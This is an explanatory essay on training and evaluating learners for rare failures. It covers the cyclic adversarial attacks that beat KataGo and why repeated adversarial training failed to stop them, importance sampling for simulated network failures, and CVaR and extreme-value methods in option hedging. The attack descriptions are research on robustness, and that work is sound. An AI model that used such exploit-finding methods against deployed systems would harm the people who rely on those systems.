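The obvious remedy is adversarial training, in which the program trains on the situations that an attacker exploits. In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. With these starting positions, as with the simulator that the plant's owner needed, the learner encounters a rare failure more often than it normally would.

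The defence worked against the attack it was designed for, cutting the original attacker's win rate to 0%. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues retrained the attacker against the improved KataGo and brought its win rate back to 92%. The new attack was a slight variant of the old one, and the retraining took 8% of the compute used for the defence. That figure probably understates the attack's relative compute, since the defence total seems to include all of KataGo's training since December 2022, most of which was ordinary self-play.

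The same thing happened in 2024. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, describes an attacker that won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network playing at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from those games to the training data, and by May the attacker's win rate had fallen to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which formed a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games against the May network.

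A human who understands one of these attacks can defend against all of them by capturing the group in the middle in time. KataGo's network learned the cases in its training data but not this general rule. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu listed about ten features that vary among ring positions, such as the size of the ring, whether the group inside it can survive, and whether it contains another ring. Ten features with only two possible values each would give 1,024 kinds of position. Wu expects any one attacker to find and exploit one or two kinds that work, leaving the other kinds available to later attackers.

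Training on examples of known disasters therefore protects against those disasters but, at least in Go, does little against closely similar ones. The plant's owner would have the same problem if a policy trained on records of broken bearings learned to slow the plant down when bearings were worn but kept running it hard when a pump was leaking.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that involves no ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and predicts that it will capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits. Wu commented that the exact version of the repetition rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. When he changed the rule in positions where it decided the game, the network's predictions stayed the same.

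### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If each patch stops only one attack, one response is to keep patching. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo, and repeated this cycle nine times. When training KataGo, they used the attacker in 18% of the games and self-play in the rest, to preserve KataGo's general strength.

At 256 visits, each new version soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on. The last attacker, which no version trained against, still won 42% of games against the ninth version at 65,536 visits.

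The researchers also trained a fresh attacker that had never played the first eight versions. It started from an early stage of the original attacker's training, before that program had learned to exploit rings. The new attacker still learned a cyclic attack, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program.

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) and training the defences took 282, so defending against a known attack took about one eighteenth as much computation as finding it. Tseng and colleagues take some hope from this, because a way of generating many different attacks with less computation might eventually cover enough of them. However, the defence training weakened the network in normal play. At 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 network won 66%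 of its games against the ninth version.

### A different kind of network

Wu attributed the weakness partly to convolution. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, but a retrained attacker beat it with a cyclic attack in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

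Training this attacker took more than four times as much compute in total as training the transformer. But even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, so convolution can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, though they allow that a much deeper transformer might do better.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for a mixed network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. This network and a purely convolutional one both played the original attacker from 24 openings that already contained a ring. Over 720 games, the attack succeeded 70.4% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. However, the researchers did not retrain the attacker, and the earlier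 defences had also done well until the attacker was retrained. Both networks had also learned from human games, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether self-play would produce the same improvement.

### How much the defences bought

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat, especially when it had time to search. The table gives the attackers' results from Wang et al. and Tseng et al.

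| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2024 network, trained on known attacks | Retrained | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 network, trained on known attacks | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds | Final | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh | 512 | 81% |
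| After nine rounds | Fresh | 4,096 | 4% |

The defence worked much better against the fresh attacker with more search. At 4,096 visits, the attacker won only 4% of games, and its progress had stalled by the end of training. At 256 visits, it was winning more than 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended network. A system that has to act quickly would therefore benefit much less from this defence than one that can search for a long time.

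These win rates are also poor forecasts for the plant, because its failures are accidents, while the attackers trained specifically to make KataGo fail. They trained for thousands of GPU-days with unrestricted access to its network. KataGo had been in public use for about three years before the attack, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses in that time.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compares the damage done when an adversary removes some of the moves available to programs trained by self-play with the damage done when moves are removed at random. This gives a rough measure of the difference between an opponent and bad luck. In a small poker game with 50 states, the adversary did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal. In a version with 5,531 states, it did 4.8 times as much. The exact ratios are specific to these games, but the gap grew with complexity,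 and most real environments are far more complex than either.

An opponent who hunts for failures is therefore a harsher test than nature, and harsher than the plant's owner needs. Such opponents can still be useful in training, and some researchers train electricity-grid controllers against simulated opponents that attack power lines. The Go results carry over most directly to cases where conditions change. A formerly rare situation can become common without an opponent causing it, and KataGo's record in ordinary games gave almost no warning of how it would play in such a situation.

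### Where things stand in 2026

KataGo has now moved to transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go-analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the new networks are significantly stronger and misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no results for cyclic attacks. The most recent KataGo network that researchers appear to have tested against a retrained attacker is the one from May 2024, so it is unclear how well the current program would resist such an attacker.

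Blind spots persist even on the 9-by-9 board, which has 81 points compared with 361 on the full board. In February 2026, KataGo's developers enlarged their collection of analysed openings for the smaller board by about 70% and resolved various blind spots in the process.

Both Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues suggested training a program against a varied group of opponents instead of a single copy of itself. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) tested one such method, league training, in a different two-player game. It froze each trained policy and then trained a new opponent to exploit it. On a scale where lower is better, league training scored 0.94 from either side, while two agents that learned alongside each other scored 0.96 from one side and 0.91 from the other. Every policy eventually lost more than half of its games to the opponent trained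 against it.

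## A telecommunications network: practising rare failures in simulation

KataGo lost to an opponent trained to exploit it, but links in a telecommunications network usually fail by chance, and engineers often know roughly how frequently. Instead of waiting for failures, a learner that has this rate can practise in a simulator where they happen more often and use importance sampling to correct for the higher rate.

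In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) turned this idea into an algorithm and tried it on a network linking ten North American cities.

### The cheapest network

Each pair of cities initially exchanges 3 to 60 gigabytes of data per second, and demand grows by about 3% a year. Building a link costs $500,000 a mile. For each gigabyte per second, delivered traffic earns $1,000 per mile a day, while undelivered traffic costs $200,000 per mile an hour.

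The cheapest way to connect ten cities is a tree, which has nine links and exactly one route between any two cities. No other design does better on an ordinary day, because no money goes on spare routes. But a single failed link cuts the network in two. Each link has a 1 in 1,460 chance of failing on any day, which works out to about one failure every four years, and stays down for about 12 hours. For traffic that earns $1,000 a day, the penalty for those 12 hours is $2.4 million, or 2,400 days of revenue. A link fails every 1,460 days on average, so even traffic that crosses only one link loses money in the long run.

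With nine links, at least one fails on about 0.6% of days. (Frank and colleagues give 0.00896, which doesn't follow from their own figure of 1/1,460.)

### Correcting for extra failures

The method divides the environment into two parts. At each step, a rare event happens with probability ε, which can differ between states, and otherwise the step is an ordinary one. The overall probability of each next state is therefore

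p = (1 − ε)f + εg

Here f gives the probabilities of the next state on an ordinary step, and g gives them after a rare event. The agent's action a appears in f but not in g or ε, so the agent can prepare for a failure but can't make one more or less likely. The definition also requires rare events to have a large effect on the value function, which excludes rare but harmless faults.

The simulator needs only one adjustable setting, the probability ε̂ (epsilon-hat) of a simulated rare event. Importance sampling then multiplies each result by the true probability of that kind of step divided by its simulated probability:

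w = ε / ε̂ after a rare event

w = (1 − ε) / (1 − ε̂) after an ordinary step

If an event with a true probability of 0.001 happens in half of all simulated steps, its weight is 0.002, and an ordinary step has a weight of 1.998.

The plant from the first section shows that the weights work. Suppose it runs hard every day, and each repair bill is counted on the day that caused it. An ordinary day earns 10 and a day with a failure loses 4,990. After weighting, these results become 19.98 and −9.98. Each occurs half the time in the simulator, so the average is 5, the same as in reality. The standard deviation of a day's result falls from 158 at the natural failure rate to 15 with weighting.

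### How often to simulate a failure

Simulating more failures is not always better. The table shows how many simulated days it takes to estimate the plant's daily average with a standard error of 1.

| Share of simulated days with a failure | Weight of a failure | Weight of an ordinary day | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the true rate) | 1 | 1 | 25,000 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.01 | 2,600 |
| 33% | 0.003 | 1.5 | 200 |
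| 50% | 0.002 | 1.998 | 220 |
| 99% | 0.001 | 99.9 | 10,000 |

At 99%, ordinary days have become the rare event, and each one that does turn up moves the estimate a long way.

Frank and colleagues set the rate according to how much rare events contribute to the value of a state. Call the contribution of rare events T and that of ordinary steps U. The simulated rate is then

ε̂ = |T| / (|T| + |U|)

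For the plant, T is 0.001 × (−4,990), or −4.99, and U is 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, so the best rate is about one third.

In a larger problem, T and U depend on the values of later states, which the algorithm is still trying to learn. The algorithm, called REASA (rare events adaptive stochastic approximation), therefore learns everything together:

1. Start with a simulated failure rate of one half in every state.
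2. At each step, let the policy choose an action, and use ε̂ to decide whether a rare event happens. The simulator produces the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Calculate the weight w and update the value with V(s) ← V(s) + α[w(r + γV(s′)) − V(s)]. This is Sutton's temporal-difference rule with the weight added.
4. After a rare event, move the running estimate of T towards ε(r + γV(s′)). After an ordinary step, move U towards (1 − ε)(r + γV(s′)).
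5. Recalculate ε̂ from T and U, keeping it slightly above 0 and slightly below 1 so that both kinds of step continue to occur.

Frank and colleagues proved that the estimated values converge to the true ones under standard mathematical conditions.

Step 3 weights one transition at a time, which reduces a serious problem with weighting whole sequences. If half of all simulated days have a failure, ten days in a row without one occur about once in 1,024 attempts and have a combined weight of about 1,014. In reality, 99% of ten-day periods have no failures. An estimate based on whole sequences would depend on a few samples with very large weights. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, a 2025 paper on rare events in queues, cites earlier work showing that weighting states instead of whole sequences can greatly reduce the variance. REASA still has some of this problem because it also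 uses eligibility traces, which pass each correction back to recently visited states and multiply several weights together.

### Testing the method

The first test used randomly generated decision problems with ten ordinary states and one rare state. The rare event had a probability of 0.001 and gave a reward of about 10,000, compared with about 1 for an ordinary step. The researchers made the event beneficial instead of disastrous so they could include an older method that only works with positive rewards, but the difficulty of learning from rare events is the same.

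For every step that REASA took, the ordinary temporal-difference learner got 2,300 real steps, enough for a 90% chance of seeing at least one rare event. Averaged over 70 runs, its estimates were still worse than REASA's. REASA did almost as well as the older method, which must know and control every transition probability in the simulator.

The second test used the ten-city network and a simple policy that builds a tree and adds capacity whenever a link reaches 90% of its limit. REASA converged to a 15.5% chance of a failure each day, so each link fails about every 54 days instead of every 1,460. Its estimate of the policy's value converged quickly. The ordinary learner's estimates varied widely and converged slowly, but reached the same value in longer runs. That agreement suggests the error in the stated failure probability did not affect the comparison.

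Speed matters because each training episode covers ten simulated years, and the simulator has to route all the traffic again for each day. But the experiment only measured how good the tree policy was, and no learner chose to build a second route.

The discount factor, which Frank and colleagues set at 0.95, would also be a problem for anyone using these values to make that choice. If each step is a day, as the daily revenue suggests, all future days together count for only as much as 20 undiscounted days. A planner would then compare the full cost of a new link with about three weeks' worth of avoided outages, although the link might last for decades.

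### Learning a policy as well as scoring one

REASA evaluates a fixed policy. Learning a better policy is harder because the most useful failure rate to simulate can change whenever the policy does. Importance sampling is sensitive to such changes because, as *Stochastic Optimization with Optimal Importance Sampling* (2025) stresses, an effective sampling distribution must closely match the underlying model.

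Ciosek and Whiteson (2017) trained the policy and the sampling distribution together in *OFFER*. They also wanted to avoid having to specify the dangerous events in advance. An engineer may know that a tornado makes a helicopter unstable, but not whether tornadoes affect the choice between policies or which simulator settings produce a tornado. OFFER alternates between improving the policy on weighted data and adjusting conditions such as the wind to make the next policy update less noisy.

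One test was a version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to get out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times larger. OFFER did substantially better than the same learning method without adjusted sampling. But in this test OFFER could adjust only the probability of the rare event, so the result shows little about whether it can discover unknown dangers.

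*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applies REASA's approach to edge computing, in which small servers near mobile base stations run programs for nearby users. When a user moves, the operator can move their service to a closer server, which shortens delays but uses resources each time. Servers occasionally fail, so the operator can also keep a backup on another server, which takes up storage. *FIRE* argues that a learner trained on failures at their natural rate may learn that backups aren't worth the storage.

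FIRE keeps REASA's weights but learns a value Q for each action in each state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[w(r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum means that the update is calculated as if the agent will take the best available action b at the next step, instead of following a fixed policy. Siew and colleagues proved that this update converges to the optimal policy when the values are stored in a table. The proof doesn't cover their neural-network versions, which larger problems need.

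With nine base stations and a failure cost of 15,000, the learned value of putting the backup on a different server from the service was −15, compared with −75 for having no backup and −81 for a backup on the same server. A backup on the same server presumably had the lowest value because it uses storage and fails along with the service.

In a later test with one user, a failure cost 500 and had a probability of 0.01 per time slot, while ordinary delays cost between 2 and 10. The researchers trained each policy ten times and then ran it with failures at their natural rate. FIRE's policy had lower costs during failures and on average, but higher costs in normal slots because backups added to the cost. The most informative comparison is with a learner that also had backups available but trained at the natural failure rate. That learner avoided the high failure costs in some runs but was much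 less consistent. FIRE also had lower average costs in a test with 13 users.

A failure every 100 slots is not very rare, so an ordinary learner sees many of them. Siew and colleagues chose this rate partly because failures would add less to the expected cost if they happened only once every 1,000 slots. Extra practice should help more when failures are both rarer and costlier, but these tests don't measure that.

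Siew and colleagues also tried to serve users who are willing to take more risk. Their method chooses at random between FIRE's policy and one trained without failures, and picks the second more often for users with a higher risk tolerance. This raised both the average cost and the cost of failures. A sensible risk-taker would expect a lower average cost in return for occasional large losses, but the second policy could not learn which risks were worth taking because its training included no failures.

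### When the failure rate is wrong

FIRE and REASA still need the true failure probability. Frank and colleagues say a learner could estimate it from data but expect this to be difficult in practice. In the ten-city network, nine links produce about 22 failures in ten years, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 20%. The plant would have fewer than four failures in ten years of hard running, so the standard error would be more than 50%. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) describes a broader version of the problem. The weights should compare the simulator with the real world, but in practice nobody knows the real distribution explicitly.

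If the assumed failure rate is wrong, the estimated loss from failures is wrong by the same factor. In the earlier example, the plant's failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 after training. If half of all simulated days have a failure, each failure gets a weight of 0.0002, and the estimated loss is 0.5 a day. After the change, the same weights still give an estimate of 0.5, although the true loss is now ten times that, at 5. Practising more failures with the same weights will not correct the error, even if the learner has estimated the loss from each failure exactly.

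The problem is easy to fix once somebody notices it. The simulated failures are still valid examples, so the engineer can keep them and repeat the learning with new weights. The engineer can also do this for a range of possible rates to see where the preferred policy changes. For the plant, it changes at about 1 in 5,000.

A change in the failure rate is easier to notice in the network than in the plant because there are more links to watch. If each link's failure rate rises tenfold, the operator sees a failure about every 16 days instead of every 160.

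Reweighting examples can't correct for a change in what failures look like. If storms begin to cut several links at once and the simulator cuts only one at a time, the learner has no examples of these failures to reweight.

### Failures that the agent causes

The assumption that failures don't depend on the agent's actions also doesn't hold for the plant, because maintenance prevents failures. This is easy to fix when there are only two actions, since each can have its own failure rate. It is harder to fix for a walking robot, because its chance of falling depends on its whole policy, which changes throughout training.

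*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) changes the conditions around a robot instead of directly changing its failure rate. The simulator varies conditions such as the terrain and the force of a push, whose intended probabilities are known. A second model learns from the robot's attempts which conditions tend to lead to failure. The robot then practises those conditions more often, and weights correct for the change in their frequency. Failure rates fell by 59–67% in walking and object-handling tasks, and by 8–25% on benchmarks for robots that follow instructions in words.

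Those figures compare the final system with the policy before the extra training, so some of the improvement could come from training for longer. In three tasks where robots learned from demonstrations, He and colleagues also compared the targeted system with one given extra training on randomly chosen examples. The targeted system had fewer failures.

Practising failures can make ordinary behaviour worse. He and colleagues showed this on a small classification problem with two training sets of equal size. One set covered ten kinds of exception and one ordinary region, and the other covered one kind of exception and ten ordinary regions. Training on the first set gave 77.2% accuracy on the nine exceptions missing from the second, compared with 45.4% after training on the second. On ordinary cases, accuracy was 70.8% with the first set and 92.4% with the second. The full system can therefore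 keep the original policy for ordinary conditions and switch to the specially trained one when the predicted risk is high. The weights can't prevent the problem, because they only change how much each collected example counts and can't replace missing examples.

*BlinkMimic* (2026) trains a simulated humanoid robot to copy recorded movements and directs some of its practice to the places where it fails. During training, the policy acts with added noise, so its failures may differ from those of the finished policy. The method therefore regularly tests the version meant for deployment and starts 15% of practice attempts at or shortly before the points where that version failed. This method is meant to remove failures, whereas REASA is meant to weigh them correctly against other costs.

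Sometimes the aim is only to estimate how likely a disaster is. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) treats this probability as a value function, with a reward of 1 for reaching a disaster and 0 otherwise. The probability then satisfies the Bellman equation, and importance sampling can speed up the estimate.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare outputs from language models, with language-model agents in mind. A model chooses each word or part of a word at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same request can very occasionally lead to a disastrous result. The researchers altered a copy of the model to make the rare output more common, sampled from the copy, and reweighted the results to correct for the change. For events with probabilities between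 one in ten million and one in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the work of altering the model.

The altered copy has to produce all the likely ways of failing, not just the easiest to find. If a failure can happen in two equally likely ways and the copy almost never produces one of them, most estimates will be half the true probability, and an occasional one will be far too high.

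Precision is still limited. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is close enough to tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but would be too imprecise for the plant's owner, whose best policy changes when the failure rate differs by a factor of five.

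## Option hedging: training on the worst losses instead of the average

Importance sampling helps a learner estimate an average correctly, but some businesses, such as banks that sell stock options, care more about their worst results than their average ones. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date. The seller collects a small payment at the start and usually owes nothing. But if the share ends far above the strike, the seller has to pay the difference.

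Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, simulated an option of this kind. The share starts at 100, the strike is 140, and the option lasts 63 trading days. The price moves a little every day and also jumps about once in ten years, typically upwards by about 50%. With these settings, a fair price for the option is about 0.5. The seller owes nothing about 98.5% of the time, but owes more than 80 about one time in a thousand.

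The seller can hedge by owning some of the shares, because their gain when the price rises offsets some of what the seller owes on the option. The seller has to buy them before the price jumps. Holding 0.6 of a share throughout gains about 74 if the price goes from 100 to 223, which covers most of the 83 owed. But the same holding loses 6 if the price falls from 100 to 90. The seller has to decide every day how much to hold, and "deep hedging" means training a neural network to make that decision.

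### Averaging only the worst outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at the 95% level is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, and at the 99.9% level, in the worst 0.1%. The table compares two made-up hedging policies, each with 100 equally likely outcomes.

| | Light hedging | Heavy hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Result in 99 cases | Gain of 2 | Gain of 0.5 |
| Result in the other case | Loss of 100 | Loss of 10 |
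| Average | Gain of 0.98 | Gain of 0.395 |
| CVaR at 95% | Loss of 18.4 | Loss of 1.6 |
| CVaR at 99% | Loss of 100 | Loss of 10 |

For light hedging, the worst five cases are one loss of 100 and four gains of 2, so the CVaR at 95% is (100 − 8)/5, or 18.4. Light hedging is better on average, but heavy hedging has the better CVaR. Value-at-risk, a common alternative, is only the cut-off where the worst 5% begins. Here the cut-off is a gain of 2 for light hedging and 0.5 for heavy hedging, so the loss of 100 does not affect value-at-risk.

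For the plant with the 500 repair bill, hard running is better on average, but maintenance is better by CVaR at the 95% level, because hard running earns much less in its worst 5% of years.

### One path in a thousand

The simplest way to train on CVaR is to simulate many price paths, average the worst losses, and adjust the network to reduce that average. At the 99.9% level, only 50 paths in a batch of 50,000 affect the adjustment, so a few unusual ones can shift it in the wrong direction.

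Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, ran into this problem with a one-year option on a basket of four US bank shares. A network trained on the worst 7.5% of outcomes lost an average of 5.29 in the worst 1% of test paths. A network trained on the worst 1% lost an average of 9.42 in those paths, even though it was trained to reduce that very loss. Zhang and Godin suggest that sparse samples made the second network's training unstable.

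The method can also fail to learn from its successes. If a policy happens to avoid a large loss on a path, that path is no longer among the worst, so the learner ignores it. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) calls this "blindness to success".

Pérez Mendoza and Godin get more information from the paths they already have, rather than adding bad paths by simulating more jumps and reweighting them, as in the telecommunications network.

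### Extrapolating from moderate losses

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates very rare extremes from less rare ones. Its main result here dates from the 1970s. For a broad class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. Pérez Mendoza and Godin use it in four steps:

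1. Choose a threshold u. The method tries 20 candidates between the 80th and 99th percentiles of the simulated losses and uses a statistical test to find one above which the curve fits acceptably.
2. Take every loss above u and subtract u from it. Call the results excesses, and calculate their mean m and variance v.
3. Fit the curve. It gives the probability that an excess is larger than y as (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the probability falls. The values that match the mean and variance are ξ = ½(1 − m²/v) and σ = m(1 − ξ).
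4. Extrapolate to the level α that matters. If a fraction p of losses exceeds u, then s = p/(1 − α) and

CVaR = u + m[1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

Suppose 5% of losses exceed a threshold of 10, and the excesses have a mean of 4 and a variance of 32. Then ξ is 0.25 and σ is 3. For the 99.9% level, s is 0.05/0.001, or 50, and the estimated CVaR is about 40.5. With 100,000 paths, this estimate uses the 5,000 losses above the threshold instead of only the worst 100.

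However, the CVaR estimate depends heavily on ξ. With the same mean excess, a ξ of 0 would give a CVaR of 29.6, and a ξ of 0.4 would give 51.8. Lowering the threshold provides more data for estimating ξ, but the theorem holds only for high thresholds, so the curve may no longer fit. Pérez Mendoza and Godin point out that passing the statistical test doesn't prove the curve is right. If no threshold passes, their method goes back to averaging the worst losses.

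An earlier version of the method changed the policy's parameters one at a time to see how each affected the estimate. That would be very slow for this hedging network, which has nearly 10,000 parameters. Pérez Mendoza and Godin showed that, with the threshold held fixed, a computer can calculate every parameter's effect at once.

### Testing on large price jumps

Pérez Mendoza and Godin compared two networks, each with four hidden layers of 56 units, that observed the share price, the time left and the current holding. A limit on borrowing stopped the networks from placing ever larger bets to win back earlier losses. Both trained on the same simulated paths to minimise CVaR at the 99.9% level. They differed only in how they estimated CVaR, with one averaging the worst losses and the other using extreme value theory.

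The first test used 100,000 new paths from the simulator. The second used 3,000 paths chosen because the option's payoff was in its top 0.1%, which means a final share price above about 223 under the simulator's settings. Negative numbers in the table are profits.

| Loss | Ordinary paths, averaging | Ordinary paths, extreme value theory | Extreme paths, averaging | Extreme paths, extreme value theory |
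|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The two networks look almost the same on ordinary paths but very different on extreme ones. The overall average barely shows this, because a difference of 7.46 on one path in a thousand changes it by less than 0.01. Similarly, KataGo's weakness did not show in its record in ordinary games.

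Two details make the size of the improvement uncertain. About 100 of the 100,000 ordinary paths should have been as extreme as those in the second test, and the averaging network should have lost more than 49.22 on about five of them. Its largest loss on ordinary paths was only 50.09, which is lower than expected from the second test. The advantage of extreme value theory also persisted at every training size from 50,000 to 400,000 paths, and neither network improved steadily with more data. If the averaging network did worse because it had too few bad paths, having 400 of them instead of 50 should have helped.

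The second test also selected paths by what an unhedged seller would owe, and a hedged seller may lose most on different paths. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that the result does not show an equal reduction in overall risk. Neither network trained on the average loss, so the experiment compares two ways of estimating CVaR and doesn't show whether CVaR is a better objective than the average.

Most importantly, the extreme test paths came from the same market model as the training paths. The jumps were no larger or more frequent than in training, so the test doesn't show how the policies would do in a changed market.

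CVaR itself offers some protection if a known disaster becomes more frequent, because averaging over only the worst 10% of outcomes gives them ten times their usual weight. Suppose the plant's owner looks at the worst 10% of days while the failure rate is still 1 in 10,000 and a failure costs 5,000. Hard running earns an average of 5 on those days, the same as it will earn across all days once the rate rises to 1 in 1,000. The owner would therefore choose maintenance before the rate rises. CVaR cannot help with events outside the training model, because they have no weight to multiply.

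### Putting a limit on extreme costs

An agent can also maximise average reward while keeping harm within a limit. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives a separate signal for harm, called the cost. The limit usually applies to the average cost, so a policy can satisfy a limit of 25 with a cost of 0 in half of its runs and 50 in the other half.

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety margin to the average cost. Its algorithm, EVO, fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the costs above the average and uses a high percentile of the excesses as the margin. The average cost plus the margin must stay below the limit. A policy with an average cost of 15 and a margin of 12 would fail a limit of 25. EVO also replays rare, extreme examples more often during training.

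Gao and colleagues tested EVO on eight simulated robot tasks, such as reaching a goal without entering hazards and running without breaking a speed limit. Once EVO had learned to meet the cost limit, its average cost stayed within it, and its rewards were similar to those of a standard method that limits only the average cost. They also scored each method by dividing its average reward by the share of training runs that broke the limit. EVO came first on seven of the eight tasks, though some of its leads were tiny, such as 0.250 against 0.245.

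This is weaker evidence about catastrophes than the name suggests. EVO's theoretical guarantee of zero violations applies to the expected cost, not to every run. The algorithm also shrinks the margin whenever the average cost is below the limit, so the weight given to extreme costs still depends on the average. In the speed tasks, the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step above the limit, so a bad run consists of many small violations. None of the eight tasks includes a single rare event that costs as much as thousands of ordinary steps.

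### Exponential utility

Both CVaR and EVO's margin depend on where somebody draws a line between normal and extreme outcomes. Exponential utility needs no line. It scores a policy with total reward R as

J = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

where a negative β makes the agent averse to risk. When β is close to 0, J is approximately the average reward plus β/2 times the variance. Setting β to −0.001 gives light hedging from the earlier example a score of 0.93 and heavy hedging 0.39. At −0.01 the scores are 0.24 and 0.39, so heavy hedging wins.

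All outcomes count towards the score, but the rare ones can still dominate it. At a β of −0.1, the average of exp(βR) for light hedging is about 221, and the single loss of 100 contributes 220 of that. Exponential utility changes how much a disaster matters, but it doesn't help the learner find one. A learner that has never seen the loss would treat light hedging as a certain gain of 2.

In *Beyond Expectation*, Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) built a learning algorithm around this objective. In a small grid world with a cliff along one edge, their risk-averse agent stayed farthest from the cliff and took 17 steps on average, compared with 15.45 for the risk-neutral version. Three methods based on CVaR kept no consistent distance from the edge. However, the agent in this world always moves in the direction it chooses, so a fully trained agent walking beside the cliff is in no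 danger.

They also tested the algorithm on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The agent had only the current blood glucose level and no information about meals. The risk-averse agent kept glucose stable, while a risk-neutral agent gave so much insulin that glucose fell to a fatal level. The main comparison covers one adult patient and uses a different learning algorithm for the risk-neutral agent, so attitude to risk may not explain the whole difference.

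A third test used real share prices. Jonnalagadda and colleagues trained the agents on data from 2013 to 2019 and chose β using results from 2020. In the test years, 2021 to 2023, the chosen agent earned 22%, while all the agents with a β of 0 or more lost between 50% and 90%. Those years included the sharp US interest-rate rises of 2022, so this is some evidence that risk aversion can help when conditions change. But a rival method based on CVaR earned 47% over the same period and fell less from its highest point.

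### Plans that the seller later abandons

Minimising tail risk over a whole period can lead to time-inconsistency, a problem that minimising the average loss does not have. The best plan today may require the seller to do something tomorrow that the seller will then consider too risky. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) describes risk aversion as a less well-known cause of time-inconsistency than hyperbolic discounting, which can make people break their own resolutions.

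*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (Marzban, Delage and Li, 2021) gives an example with two steps. A share starts at 100 and moves to 150, 100 or 80 with equal probability, then moves again. The seller of an option with a strike of 100 wants to minimise the average loss in the worst 40% of final outcomes. The best plan is to buy 0.93 of a share now and cut the holding to 0.50 if the price falls to 80. But a seller who recalculates after the fall will want to keep only 0.36.

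By then the seller has lost about 19 on the shares, and most of the outcomes still possible belong to the worst 40% of the original set. The original plan therefore averages over most of them, which makes it fairly tolerant of risk. The new calculation is more cautious because it averages only the worst 40% of what can still happen. The original plan gives a CVaR of 26.36, but if the seller is going to recalculate, the true CVaR is 27.94, and money set aside based on the plan will be about 6% too little.

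One solution is to commit to the original plan. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, simulated this with an agent that walks past a lava pit. The committed agent took more risk at the start and then, having survived, kept farther from the pit. After bad luck, a committed agent becomes less cautious, as with the seller who has lost money on shares.

Another solution, nested CVaR, builds risk aversion into every step. It replaces the average over next states in the Bellman equation with a CVaR, so the plan preferred today always remains the preferred plan later. The drawback is that the caution compounds with each step. For example, a bet might win 1 with probability 0.9 and lose 1 with probability 0.1. At the 90% level, nested CVaR values each such bet at −1, so a series of ten is worth −10, although the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion.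 Gagne and Dayan also show that, at this level, nested CVaR treats a 5% risk of death at each step as a 50% risk. A reward three steps away then keeps only an eighth of its value, even though the chance of surviving to collect it is 86%.

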